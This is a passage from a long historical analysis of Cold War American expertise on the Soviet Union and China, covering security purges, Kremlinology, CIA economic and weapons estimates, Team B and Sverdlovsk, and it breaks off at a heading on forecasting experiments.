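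Mosely and his lawyers collected more than fifty affidavits, including about a dozen each from ambassadors and intelligence officers. George Kennan, the diplomat who had conceived the policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote that the inquiry "plays directly into communist hands". Another supporter vouched for Mosely's "old New England stock". The government restored his clearances after six months, and he continued consulting for decades. A young lecturer with the same past but without such connections would have had a much harder time.

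The historian H. Stuart Hughes is a less certain case. The Harvard Crimson's *Hughes Named Associate Head Of Russian Research Center* described him as a State Department expert in foreign intelligence when Harvard appointed him in 1948. By a common account, he soon lost the post because his support for Henry Wallace, the left-wing candidate for president that year, embarrassed Carnegie. If so, a foundation's unease led to his removal, and no clearance board was involved.

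### The China Hands

The American diplomats known as the China Hands fared much worse than Mosely. After Mao Zedong's Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Senator Joseph McCarthy and others accused these diplomats of having "lost" China by favouring the Communists. The best known were John Service, John Paton Davies and John Carter Vincent.

The State Department was unlikely to find better area experts than Service and Davies. They had grown up as friends in Sichuan, where their fathers worked for Christian missions. In 1944 both visited Mao's headquarters at Yan'an. Service reported that Washington could not assume that its ally, Chiang Kai-shek, would prevail. Davies wrote of the Communists that "China's destiny is not Chiang's but theirs".

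Service describes his own case in *1950s McCarthy Witch Hunt*, published by the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' professional body. The FBI had arrested him in 1945 on suspicion of passing classified documents to *Amerasia*, a magazine on Asian affairs, but a grand jury declined to indict him. After McCarthy named him in 1950, the State Department's loyalty board investigated and told him that June that it was satisfied, but new accusations kept reopening the case. The government then lowered the standard for dismissal from reasonable grounds for thinking an official disloyal to reasonable doubt about his loyalty. The later rule that vetters must resolve any doubt in favour of national security has the same effect.

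In November 1951 a higher body, the Loyalty Review Board, held its own hearing. One of its staff asked whether the "C-C Clique" in Service's reports meant the Chinese Communists. The clique was a right-wing faction of Chiang's own party, named after two brothers called Chen. When Service read the transcript, he realised that the board had switched charges, from the one he had come to answer, that he was a Communist or associated with Communists, to wilful disclosure of confidential information. The board ruled against him, and the State Department dismissed him in December. Six years later the Supreme Court ordered his reinstatement.

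The disclosure charge was more serious. Service had talked to the editor of *Amerasia* in a hotel room where the government was listening, and an adjudicator today would certainly ask about that. But the board's evidence was an incomplete and garbled transcript, and the Justice Department said the original no longer existed.

Davies went through nine examinations between 1949 and 1954, according to ChinaFile's *The ‘Breaking of an Honorable Career’*, a review of his memoirs by the China scholar Roderick MacFarquhar. The first eight found no disloyalty. The ninth board examined his "judgment, discretion and reliability" instead and found against him. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, dismissed him on November 5, 1954, and Davies set up a furniture factory in Peru. The government restored his clearance in 1969, when he was about sixty.

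The State Department's board cleared Vincent, but the Loyalty Review Board ruled against him. President Truman ordered a new review, and Dulles, who inherited the case, let Vincent retire. O. Edmund Clubb, the last American official to leave Communist China, went on to run the State Department's China desk. The Los Angeles Times' *A Loyal China Hand* describes how the department suspended him as a security risk, cleared him, and then gave him a job with nothing to do, which led him to resign. E. J. Kahn's book *The China Hands* lists thirteen diplomats whose careers suffered.

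Professors had more protection. John King Fairbank, Harvard's leading China scholar, had to testify before a Senate subcommittee and a Pentagon loyalty board, but he kept his chair. He liked to point out that while Americans were questioning him about his friendship with the political scientist Qian Duansheng, Chinese officials were attacking Qian for his friendship with Fairbank.

Davies later admitted that he had underestimated how committed the Chinese Communists were to their ideology. A sceptical reviewer of Kahn's book in the Virginia Quarterly Review thought Service was learned and perceptive but had "serious limitations", and argued that American diplomacy in China had been inadequate quite apart from McCarthyism. But no board showed that any of the diplomats had worked for the Communists. Davies wrote that their accusers treated what they had "reported and predicted" as what they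 had "willed and plotted".

### Did the purge lead to Vietnam?

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense who oversaw the American escalation in Vietnam, makes the strongest claim about the harm the purge did. In *Our Government Lacked Experts...on Vietnam*, an excerpt from his memoirs, McNamara (1995) says that during the Berlin and Cuban crises President Kennedy could turn to senior men such as Kennan, who knew the Soviets intimately. He says nobody comparable knew Southeast Asia, largely because Davies, Service and Vincent had been removed. Without them, he writes, "we—certainly I—badly misread China's objectives" and took the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh for a Communist first and a nationalist second.

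Harold Ford, who worked on Vietnam at the CIA in those years, disputes this in Ford, in *Thoughts Engendered by Robert McNamara’s In Retrospect*. He agrees that the McCarthy years "decimated" the government's senior expertise on East Asia. But he shows that officials had plenty of good advice in 1964, before the major escalation:

- Early that year an interagency group judged that bombing North Vietnam would probably not work, because its leaders cared more about controlling the whole country than about saving their factories.
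- A war game that the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran ended in stalemate, with 500,000 American troops in Vietnam and draft riots at home.
- In June the CIA's Board of National Estimates doubted that the rest of Southeast Asia would quickly fall to Communism if South Vietnam did. McNamara's memoirs quote only part of its memorandum, and present it as supporting the opposite view.
- In November an intelligence panel advised that North Vietnam would probably put up with some bombing. The final report to President Johnson left this out.

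Ford had an interest in defending the CIA, where he had spent most of his career, but much of his evidence comes from published government documents. Reinstein (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in a doctoral dissertation. He argues that Kennedy, Johnson and most of their advisers used intelligence to confirm what they already believed and filtered out analyses suggesting that the United States could not win.

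McNamara could reply that he was talking about senior people. William Bundy, who ran Vietnam policy at the State Department, later admitted that top officials were often too busy to absorb the views of junior intelligence officers they had never heard of, and by 1964 Davies and Service would have been in their mid-fifties and possibly ambassadors. But rank did not help George Ball, the second most senior man in the State Department, when he wrote a scathing criticism of the war in October 1964. According to one historian whom Ford cites, McNamara was less shocked by Ball's views than by his rashness in putting them on paper.

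The purge of China experts may have mattered more because it frightened later officials than because it removed knowledge. James Thomson, a China scholar who had worked on Asia policy in government, made this case during the Vietnam War in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). According to the summary in Frog in Well's *How many times can we lose China?* (2007), Thomson describes the experts' fate as a cautionary example to the officials who came after them. Thomson also wrote that almost nobody tried to bring the purged experts back. Ford agrees that later officials were reluctant to criticise policy in East Asia.

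The surviving memoranda refute the claim that the government had no experts, and the testimony of people like Thomson and Ford is good evidence that officials remembered what had happened to earlier experts. Neither shows that Davies or Service would have changed Johnson's mind in 1964. That can't be tested, but the reception of Ball's paper suggests that they might not have.

### How an expert read Pravda

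Experts on the Soviet leadership had no interviews with its members and few friends in Moscow, so they read newspapers and noted details such as who gave which speech and where each leader stood at a parade. People called this Kremlinology, and it seemed slightly odd to outsiders. Most university Sovietologists rejected the label because they studied much more than the men at the top.

Myron Rush was one of the inventors of Kremlinology. He began as a CIA economist and moved to the analysis group of the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which also employed the spy Larry Chin. He then went to RAND, a research organisation founded by the Air Force, and taught at Cornell for 28 years, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Kremlinologist and Former Professor Myron Rush Dies at 96* (2018). He set out his best-known case in *A Neglected Source of Evidence*, which he wrote for a CIA journal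 about five years after Stalin's death in 1953.

After Stalin, Moscow's official line was that a group of leaders ruled together, including Nikita Khrushchev, the Party's first secretary. On November 3, 1955, Soviet newspapers printed a telegram in which Holyoake, a New Zealand politician, mistakenly addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary", Stalin's old title. Rush wondered why Soviet editors had published the mistake, and guessed that Khrushchev wanted Stalin's office and its powers.

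If that was right, Rush reasoned, the title of general secretary must have been a sensitive subject since Stalin's death, and Khrushchev's own title more sensitive still. So he knew where to look. A few weeks of reading turned up the following:

- Stalin's obituaries had not mentioned that he was general secretary.
- Soviet newspapers had not used the title once in the two and a half years between his death and the telegram.
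- Soviet reference books disagreed about whether he had kept the post until he died or given it up in October 1952.
- A few weeks after the telegram, the Party journal *Kommunist* mentioned Stalin's time as general secretary, for the first time since his death.
- In May 1955 *Pravda* had begun to print Khrushchev's title with a capital letter, so that *pervi sekretar* became *Pervi sekretar*.

Events then went the way Rush expected. In 1956 the Party's Central Committee elected Khrushchev under the capitalized title, and in March 1958 he also became premier.

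Rush's guess could be tested, since it would have looked much weaker if Soviet writers had gone on using Stalin's title as before. But his discoveries are not five independent pieces of evidence, because most of them would also have turned up if Khrushchev's rivals had been trying to keep the title out of use. Rush gives no count of small changes in *Pravda* that turned out to mean nothing, and there must have been many. Others could also see that Khrushchev was rising. *From the July Plenum (1955) to the 20th Party Congress*, an in-house CIA study, describes him as unquestionably "number one" from early 1955, though without the full support of his colleagues. The capital letter added a hint that he would not settle for being first among equals.

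Rush warned that nobody could apply the method mechanically, because a capital letter means nothing to a reader who doesn't already know who is fighting whom, and over what. He thought the generalists who wrote official estimates were free to reject a specialist's reading of a clue, but that they should then offer a plausible explanation of their own or trust their estimate less.

Scholars could occasionally compare the Soviet system's public image with its internal records. In 1941 the German army seized the Communist Party's files in the city of Smolensk, and these ended up in American hands. A White House committee was ready to dispose of them by 1954, but Mosely intervened and suggested that Merle Fainsod, a Harvard political scientist, be the first scholar to use them. Fainsod found that central controls that "looked so all-inclusive" on paper had worked much less thoroughly in practice.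 Reviewers used his 1958 book to argue against the then-popular idea of an all-powerful totalitarian state.

Rush needed a subscription to *Pravda* and years of study, but no Soviet friends, so his work is evidence against the claim that expertise always requires foreign ties. Much of the rest of Sovietology depended on people who had lived under Soviet rule. Scholars met them as refugees in Germany or as language teachers at home, which worried vetters less than friendships in Moscow would have. How accurate the experts' estimates were is a separate question.

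### The end of the partnership

The founders of Sovietology saw nothing odd about both teaching and advising the CIA. In thousands of documents from the period, Engerman found no scholar who was reluctant in principle to work for the government, though by the late 1960s many were.

Secrecy was part of the reason. Student protesters who occupied university buildings found papers that revealed hidden ties to government agencies. Project Camelot, a government-sponsored social science study that became a scandal in the mid-1960s, divided scholars. Younger academics, many of whom opposed the Vietnam War, could not believe that older scholars thought secret funding had no effect on their research. Those who had gone on exchanges to the Soviet Union resented the State Department's involvement and the organisers' close supervision of their private lives. In 1967 Mosely was still publishing essays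 praising scholars' influence on affairs of state.

Other causes had little to do with trust. The Ford Foundation shifted its focus to universities overseas and to America's own cities, and its grants for international studies fell from $48 million to $6 million in two years. Political scientists increasingly wanted to impress others in their discipline, and one described the choice between it and area studies as "rigor vs. mortis". Government agencies also became less willing to pay for general research with no immediate use.

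Engerman doubts that anyone could repeat the boom of the 1940s and 1950s. World War II had brought hundreds of scholars into government, foundations were looking for projects to fund, Congress was frightened, and few professors objected to classified work. Because these conditions all occurred within about fifteen years, the history can show how experts were trained, but not how much looser vetting or more money would achieve without the other conditions.

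In the 1970s some Sovietologists found a way to take Pentagon money again. They set up the National Council for Soviet and East European Research, which received funds from the Defense Department and let academics choose the projects without Pentagon involvement. It funded work on literature as well as politics and economics, and the scholars' reports made their way to government agencies. One of the people involved, who had long worked with the government, still insisted that the grants be especially generous to cover the "psychic cost" of working for the Defense Department.

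## Cold War estimates compared with what was later learned

While the Soviet Union existed, Western analysts could rarely check their work. After it broke up in 1991, some of its archives opened and its officials began to talk, so outsiders could compare many intelligence estimates with better evidence. An intelligence estimate is an official judgement, often with a stated uncertainty, of a rival's capabilities or intentions. A country may buy weapons it doesn't need if the estimate is too high, or be unprepared if it is too low. Americans have argued most about US estimates of the Soviet economy.

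### Moynihan's charge and Trachtenberg's defence

In 1990 and 1991 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator and former academic, accused the CIA of misinforming presidents about the Soviet economy for decades. He wrote that the agency had thought the economy about "three times as large as it turned out to be". He said the mistake had led the United States to borrow heavily in the 1980s to arm itself against a country that was collapsing at home. He wanted to abolish the agency. Newspaper columnists repeated his charge as fact.

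The CIA put Soviet output at a little over half of America's, so if Moynihan's charge is right, the true figure was about 18 percent. In *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, Trachtenberg (2018) checked the charge against the CIA's papers and academic economists' work, mainly from the mid-1960s to 1985. He accepts that in the late 1950s the agency thought the Soviet Union was catching up. Allen Dulles, its director, said so publicly in 1958. In a 1960 presidential debate, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 percent of America's and said he did not want to see it reach 60 or 90 percent.

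By January 1964 the CIA had revised its view of Soviet growth, reporting that it had fallen from between 6 and 10 percent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to Europe to brief America's allies. Bad weather explained part of the drop, and growth partly recovered. The CIA later estimated that Soviet output rose from 49 percent of America's in 1960 to 58 percent in 1975, then slipped to 55 percent by 1983.

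Trachtenberg concludes that these figures were probably too high but nowhere near as wrong as Moynihan claimed. *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (Maddison, 1998) found considerable merit in the CIA's work, particularly on growth rates. Maddison, an authority on national income, later estimated that the Soviet economy peaked relative to the American economy around 1975, at about 45 percent of its size. If he was right, the CIA's figure of 58 percent was too high by a little under a third.

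The estimates of growth were even closer. Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist, had recalculated his country's growth and rejected the official figures. Abraham Becker, a retired RAND economist, compared the rival calculations in the Kennan Institute's *U.S. Assessments of the Soviet and Post-Soviet Russian Economy* (2002). His comparison uses average annual growth rates, in percent, of net material product, the Soviet measure of national income.

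| Years | Soviet official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 1966–70 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1971–75 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 1976–80 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1981–85 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Khanin estimated that output almost doubled over the 25 years, while the CIA estimated that it grew by a factor of 2.4. Both estimates show growth slowing sharply after 1970. Becker did not believe that a difference of one percentage point a year would have led people to forecast the collapse they missed.

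CIA economists and their academic colleagues also explained the slowdown, arguing in the 1960s that the Soviet Union had grown by adding workers and machines and could not keep doing so. A 1967 estimate found that productivity growth had dropped from 2.8 percent a year in the late 1950s to 0.6 percent in the early 1960s. In July 1977 the agency predicted that total growth would fall to between 2 and 3.5 percent a year in the 1980s. By its own later figures, growth fell slightly below that range, to 1.8 percent.

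In 1991, the House intelligence committee asked a panel of outside economists to review the CIA's work on the Soviet economy. Douglas MacEachin writes in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that the panel found it hard to believe anyone could read the agency's annual public reports and conclude that the Soviet economy was booming. MacEachin ran the agency's Soviet analysis from 1984 to 1989, so he was defending his own record, but the panel had no such stake.

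The CIA did not foresee the end of the Soviet Union until late. A 1985 national estimate, written jointly by the intelligence agencies, judged that the country's troubles would not threaten the regime's control or bring economic collapse over the next five years "and for the foreseeable future". Berkowitz and Richelson point out in *The CIA Vindicated* that the five years ended just before the collapse of 1991, but this is generous to the estimate, which also covered "the foreseeable future". The CIA did become more pessimistic than the other agencies, and in September 1989 its warnings helped persuade the White House to set up a secret group to plan for Mikhail Gorbachev's fall. In a later review, based partly on interviews with the officials who had done the work, Berkowitz judged the agencies' performance generally good and sometimes outstanding.

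### Measuring an economy without market prices

Statisticians measure national output by adding up goods and services at their prices, which in a market roughly reflect what buyers will pay. Soviet planners set prices themselves, so a tractor that nobody wanted could add as much to measured output as one that farmers queued for. Managers also had reason to exaggerate what their factories made, and the government kept many statistics secret.

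The CIA therefore built its own accounts. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, James Noren, who was a CIA economist, describes how analysts collected scraps of data from Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers and estimated growth industry by industry. To compare the two economies, they also had to know what a rouble's worth of each kind of goods would cost in dollars. They consulted American companies, and even bought Soviet products and asked American manufacturers of similar ones to value them. Noren's paper appears in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a collection from a conference at which the agency and outside experts reviewed its record.

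Estimates of Soviet output relative to America's depend on which country's prices are used. In 1955 Soviet output was 53 percent of America's at dollar prices and 27 percent at rouble prices. Suppose America makes 100 units of cars and 100 of bread, and the Soviet Union makes 10 units of cars and 100 of bread. A unit of either costs one dollar in America, but in the Soviet Union, where cars are scarce, a unit of cars costs five roubles and a unit of bread costs one. Soviet output is then 55 percent of America's at dollar prices but 25 percent at rouble prices, because rouble prices give more weight to cars, which the Soviet Union makes far fewer of.

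- At dollar prices, Soviet output is 110 and American output is 200, a ratio of 55 percent.
- At rouble prices, Soviet output is 150 and American output is 600, a ratio of 25 percent.

Neither answer is wrong. A country looks richer when its output is valued in the other's prices, because it makes less of the things that are expensive at home. The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two ratios (the square root of their product), which was 38 percent for 1955 and would be 37 percent here. Dikhanov, a World Bank economist, argued that the choice of prices can affect such comparisons considerably more than hidden military spending or poor quality does. The House panel thought the CIA had invited misunderstanding by publishing a single number.

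Poor quality was nonetheless a serious problem. In 1987 Gorbachev sent inspectors into factories to stop defective goods from leaving them. The inspectors found neglected tools coated with grease and metal filings, and managers who rushed out shoddy work at the end of each month to meet their targets. The CIA made some allowance for quality and warned readers that its ratios were an upper bound.

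The best later check is a comparison of prices and quantities for 1990 by the United Nations and the OECD. They put Soviet output per person at about 32 percent of America's, while the CIA's figures implied 43 percent. Because the Soviet Union had more people, its whole economy was about 37 percent the size of America's, compared with 52 percent in the CIA's handbook. On that evidence, the agency's estimate was about 40 percent too high, not the 200 percent that Moynihan alleged. The Soviet economy was already in disorder by 1990, so the comparison may overstate the error in earlier years. Noren thought that realistic corrections would lower a Soviet-to-American output ratio of 50 percent to no less than 40 percent.

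The CIA's worst published estimate was in its *World Factbook* for 1987, which put West Germany's output per person slightly below East Germany's. MacEachin explains that one analyst had converted East German output using estimates of purchasing power, while another had converted West German output at the market exchange rate of a year when the dollar was unusually strong. Another CIA handbook from 1987 used one method for both countries and put West Germany 32 percent ahead, which may still have understated the gap.

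### What the émigré economists argued

Igor Birman had been director of planning at three Soviet factories before he emigrated in 1974. He became a Pentagon consultant and one of the CIA's fiercest critics. He thought the Soviet economy was about a fifth the size of America's and that the military took far more of it than Americans realised. He was especially scornful of a CIA estimate that consumption per person had grown faster in the Soviet Union than in the United States between 1951 and 1988, writing that "no Soviet propagandist would dare say such a thing."

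Birman was partly right. The 1990 comparison put Soviet consumption per person at 24 percent of America's, while the CIA's figures gave 28 percent, even after a cut for poor quality. But the comparison implies that his figure for the whole economy was much too low, and he never offered growth rates to replace the CIA's. Moynihan's threefold error is close to the result of treating Birman's figure as correct.

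At the Kennan Institute conference, the Russian economist Nikolai Petrakov argued that Western experts had put astonishing trust in Soviet statistics. But the CIA had cut the official growth rates heavily, as the growth table shows. His better point was that Westerners treated the Soviet economy as a slow-growing, long-term competitor and seldom asked whether it could survive.

Becker agreed that numbers need to be combined with firsthand knowledge, but he doubted that anyone could tell 1 percent growth from 3 percent growth by living in a country. Herbert Meyer, an assistant to the CIA's director in the early 1980s, had visited the Soviet Union and said he knew what 3 percent annual growth looked like and the Soviet economy could not be growing at that rate. The CIA's figure was actually just under 2 percent.

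Other critics relied on quick calculations that went badly wrong. One went roughly as follows. Suppose American and Soviet farms produced the same amount. Farming was 2 percent of the American economy and 19 percent of the Soviet one, so the American economy must be more than nine times as large. Becker applied the same reasoning to industry, which was 23 percent of the American economy and 30 percent of the Soviet one, and got an American economy only 1.3 times as large. The calculation fails because it mixes shares measured in dollars with shares measured in roubles.

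The strongest case for more area expertise comes from demography. Murray Feshbach, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, and his colleague Christopher Davis showed that Soviet infant mortality had risen by more than half during the 1970s. Life expectancy for Soviet men fell from 67 years in 1964 to about 62 in 1982. Trachtenberg notes that the CIA paid little attention to such social questions. Feshbach's findings reached the front page of the Washington Post and influenced Moynihan, who wrote in 1979 that the Soviet Union might blow up. Feshbach worked from population statistics, so his discovery did not depend on having friends in Moscow.

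### Why specialists' findings did not reach the public

Most of the CIA's warnings about the Soviet economy were public. Between 1962 and 1987 its analysts published 86 unclassified papers on the subject through a congressional committee, and its director testified there every year from 1977 to 1980. The New York Times repeatedly reported a slowdown in Soviet growth from 1964. Moynihan, who later chaired a commission on government secrecy, acknowledged that secrecy should not be blamed too much in this case.

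He still thought it did some harm. He believed presidents found the CIA's early forecasts more convincing because outsiders could not examine the statistics behind them, and that more open debate would have exposed the forecasts' weaknesses. Some evidence supports this. The economist Warren Nutter did research for the CIA in 1951 and 1952 that became part of the basis for its Soviet work, but, as Kuehn points out, the substance stayed secret for decades, so other economists could not criticise it.

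Officials used the CIA's alarming findings more than its reassuring ones. William Kaufman, a Pentagon consultant, said that beginning in 1973 and 1974 he relied heavily on its comparisons of Soviet and American military spending to argue for a larger defence budget. Noren writes that the comparisons lost popularity when the cost of Soviet forces fell below that of American ones in the 1980s, and the agency eventually dropped them.

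Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981, did the most damage to its reputation. In 1991 he wrote that neither he nor the agency's analysts had concluded that "eventually something had to give" in the Soviet economy. But he had told Congress in 1979 that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give". Although this statement was public, Moynihan relied on Turner's 1991 admission, and reporters did not check it. They also overlooked that the growth figures in Moynihan's own 1979 article were similar to the CIA's.

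It is hard to say how overestimating the size of the Soviet economy affected American policy. Moynihan blamed the error for the arms build-up of the 1980s, but in 1979 he had predicted that a declining Soviet Union might seize the oilfields of the Persian Gulf, which would have given America little reason to spend less on defence. Noren argues that the CIA's figures kept American defence spending down, because some rival analysts thought Soviet military spending was growing two or three times as fast as the CIA estimated. He is defending his own work, but the rival estimates did exist. The Pentagon also seems unlikely to have worried much less about Soviet missiles if told that the Soviet economy was 40 percent the size of America's rather than 55 percent.

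### The first Soviet bomb

American analysts underestimated the Soviet atomic project. In July 1949 they judged that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. A CIA paper repeated the old dates on September 20, more than two weeks after an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion. Secrecy had apparently kept the news from the people writing the estimate.

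The analysts did not know how much uranium the Soviets were getting from Central Asia and eastern Germany, or that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had passed its design to Moscow. British security officers had cleared Fuchs even though he had been a Communist in Germany. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, which would account for much of the analysts' error.

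Some physicists estimated the timing of the Soviet bomb more accurately. In June 1945 a group under James Franck, a Nobel laureate working on the American atomic bomb project, wrote that Soviet scientists could retrace America's steps within a few years. They based this on their knowledge of physics and of Soviet physicists' prewar work. The unexpected Soviet atomic test of 1949 helped persuade President Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb the following January.

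A few more Russian speakers at the CIA would probably not have changed this estimate much, while catching Fuchs would have done more. But the wartime project depended on refugees and immigrants such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, so a rule strict enough to exclude every scientist with Fuchs's background might also have delayed the American bomb.

### The missile gap

In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, a panel under H. Rowen Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report on nuclear defence. It warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to destroy America's bombers with intercontinental missiles. About 100 people had worked on the report, but none of the leading figures had particular knowledge of the Soviet system. Newspapers soon reported its main points. In 1958 a national intelligence estimate said the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental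 missiles by about 1962, and Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign.

The missile gap was in America's favour. U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large missile force, though they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. From August 1960, secret Corona satellites covered far more of it. In June 1961 a national estimate still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after more satellite pictures, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25.

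This case counts in favour of secrecy. If the Soviets had known exactly what the cameras could see, they could have hidden their launch sites better, and analysts could not have counted them by reading *Pravda*. But secrecy also prolonged the scare. Eisenhower could not cite the U-2 photographs without admitting that American planes were flying illegally over the Soviet Union, so voters heard the warnings but not the evidence against them.

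An area expert might have suspected that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. Myron Rush, the Kremlinologist who noticed the capital letter in Khrushchev's title, explained the bluff in a study with his RAND colleague Arnold Horelick, but only in 1963, after satellites had exposed it. By then the United States was building missiles quickly. Defense Secretary McNamara said in 1967 that the country had ended up with more than it needed because it had built them as insurance against a possible Soviet build-up.

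### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders see the same secret files as his own analysts and write rival papers on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Polish-born historian of Russia at Harvard, chaired the third panel, which is the one people usually mean by Team B. Its members included Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Thomas Wolfe, a RAND specialist on the Soviet military. Team B therefore had the area experts, clearances and access to evidence that critics of strict vetting say governments need.

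Pipes's panel argued that the CIA counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel claimed that analysts who paid attention to Russian history and Soviet military writing would see that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win such a war. The criticism had some merit, since American estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles.

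Team B's own predictions were poor. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without listening for them, and suggested that they might therefore have deployed one already. This reasoning made it impossible for a lack of evidence to count against a threat.

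Team B was also writing just as the Soviet military build-up slowed. The CIA's later figures show Soviet defence spending growing by 3.4 percent a year in 1971–75 and 1.7 percent in 1976–80. Noren concedes that the agency was slow to notice. Team B helped opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, in the debate over arms spending, though its separate effect on budgets is impossible to measure.

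The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the panel's members came from one segment of opinion. Most already thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet intentions, and more experts who shared that view would not have helped. The exercise might have been more useful if Bush had also appointed a panel of scholars who thought the CIA was too alarmed.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The government blamed contaminated meat. A Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt soon reported an accident at a military laboratory. CIA analysts came to suspect the same thing, and in March 1980 the United States publicly said the Soviet Union might have broken the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

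Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up America's biological weapons, was not convinced. The CIA consulted him in 1980, so lack of a clearance does not fully explain his doubts. He found the Soviet account plausible, and still did in 1988, when Soviet doctors came to the United States to present it.

Meselson kept investigating, though, and in 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved, he took a team to the city. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, a member of the team, interviewed the victims' families. The team mapped where the victims had been on April 2 and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. It published these findings in 1994 and counted at least 66 deaths. Although the KGB had confiscated records, two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples showing that victims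 had inhaled the anthrax.

Meselson knew his biology, but he lacked access to the place and its people, and he trusted the Soviet doctors too much. Someone familiar with how Soviet officials handled embarrassing accidents might have been more suspicious, as the émigrés were. But it was the KGB that kept him from the truth, not a ban on foreign friendships.

The argument over Sverdlovsk made it easier to doubt that Moscow was cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. The full scale of the cheating came out when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected.

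### Cybernetics and computer chips

The nearest Cold War parallel to today's worries about AI is American alarm over Soviet cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party declared cybernetics one of the major tools for creating a communist society, and Soviet scientists proposed running the economy through a network of computers. The following year Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, warned in a memorandum that by 1970 the Soviets might have factories run by self-teaching computers, which would give them a tremendous advantage.

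The Soviet Union never built the national computer network that the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov spent years promoting. Ministries did not want to share their data or lose control of their budgets, and in 1970 the leadership refused to pay for his full plan. Officials in Washington had mistaken a published ambition for a likely achievement. An area expert could have helped if she knew how Soviet ministries fought each other as well as what the Party had announced. Reading Russian was not enough, since the CIA specialists who closely followed the Soviet literature on cybernetics were among those raising the alarm.

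The agency had a stronger basis for its estimates of hardware. In 1973 it told the Commerce Department that Soviet semiconductor technology was quite backward. In 1986 it estimated that the Soviets were eight or nine years behind in advanced chips, and would have been 18 or 19 years behind without Western equipment, most of it obtained illegally. Analysts could study the chips, the machines that made them and the shopping lists of Soviet buyers, all of which are easier to judge than a plan for the future.

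In 1973, Joseph Berliner, a leading specialist on Soviet industry, offered a reason for the lag. He wrote that technology travels through publications, products and people, and that people carry it best. The Soviets relied mostly on publications and least on people. People are probably also the best source of knowledge about a rival's technology. If so, a government that discourages its analysts from meeting foreign researchers limits its most effective channel.

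### How much more expertise would have helped

| Case | Estimate | Later evidence | Cost of the error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet growth, late 1950s | Rapid catching up with America | Marked slowdown from the early 1960s | Alarm in the 1960 election | Projecting a good decade forward |
| Soviet output, 1975 | 58% of America's | About 45% | Disputed, probably small | No market prices, poor allowance for quality |
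| Soviet stability, 1985 | No collapse in the foreseeable future | Break-up in 1991 | Late planning for the end | Nobody could predict Gorbachev's choices |
| First Soviet bomb | Most probably 1953 | August 1949 | Surprise, and a push towards the hydrogen bomb | Unknown uranium supplies and undetected spies |
| Missile gap | Up to 500 missiles by about 1962 | 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 | More American missiles than needed | Too few photographs, Soviet bluff |
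| Team B | About 500 Backfires by early 1984 | Fewer than half | Support for higher arms spending | One-sided choice of experts |
| Sverdlovsk | Meselson thought tainted meat plausible | Leak from a military site | Doubt about a treaty violation | Soviet cover-up, no access |
| Cybernetics | Computer-run industry by 1970 | Never built | A brief scare | Mistaking plans for achievements |

The table gives only limited support to the claim that more area experts would have prevented serious mistakes. They would probably have helped most with cybernetics, and somewhat with Soviet living standards and Sverdlovsk. Estimates of the bomb and the missile gap depended on physical facts the Soviets were hiding. Team B is evidence against the claim, because its members knew a great deal about the Soviet Union and did worse than the analysts they criticised.

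Soviet secrecy did far more than American secrecy to keep Americans ignorant. American vetting was not the main obstacle in any of these cases, since Birman worked for the Pentagon, Meselson advised the CIA and Pipes saw the secret files. Vetting may still have kept out someone who would have corrected one of these errors.

The list may make expertise look less reliable than it was, since people remember famous mistakes and forget routine successes. In 1957 the CIA studied Khrushchev's campaign to plough up the dry grasslands of the "New Lands" for wheat. Its analysts compared the soil and weather with those of the Canadian wheat belt, reviewed sixteen years of harvests from similar Soviet regions, and concluded that yields would average little more than half of what official statements implied. A 1962 paper also found Soviet fertiliser production falling behind its plan. Such work needed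 people who knew Soviet farming and could read Soviet sources, and newspapers rarely reported it.

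## Experiments on secret information and forecasting accuracy

History can't settle whether secrets or specialist knowledge would have improved a particular estimate, such as one of Soviet missiles in 1957, because nobody can rerun events with a different analyst reading the files. Experiments come closer because researchers can put the same questions to many people, some with access to secrets and some without, and score every answer, including unremarkable ones that turn out right. They can compare specialists with non-specialists in the same way. Such experiments are rarer and less well controlled than popular accounts suggest.

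### The tournament and its scoring rule

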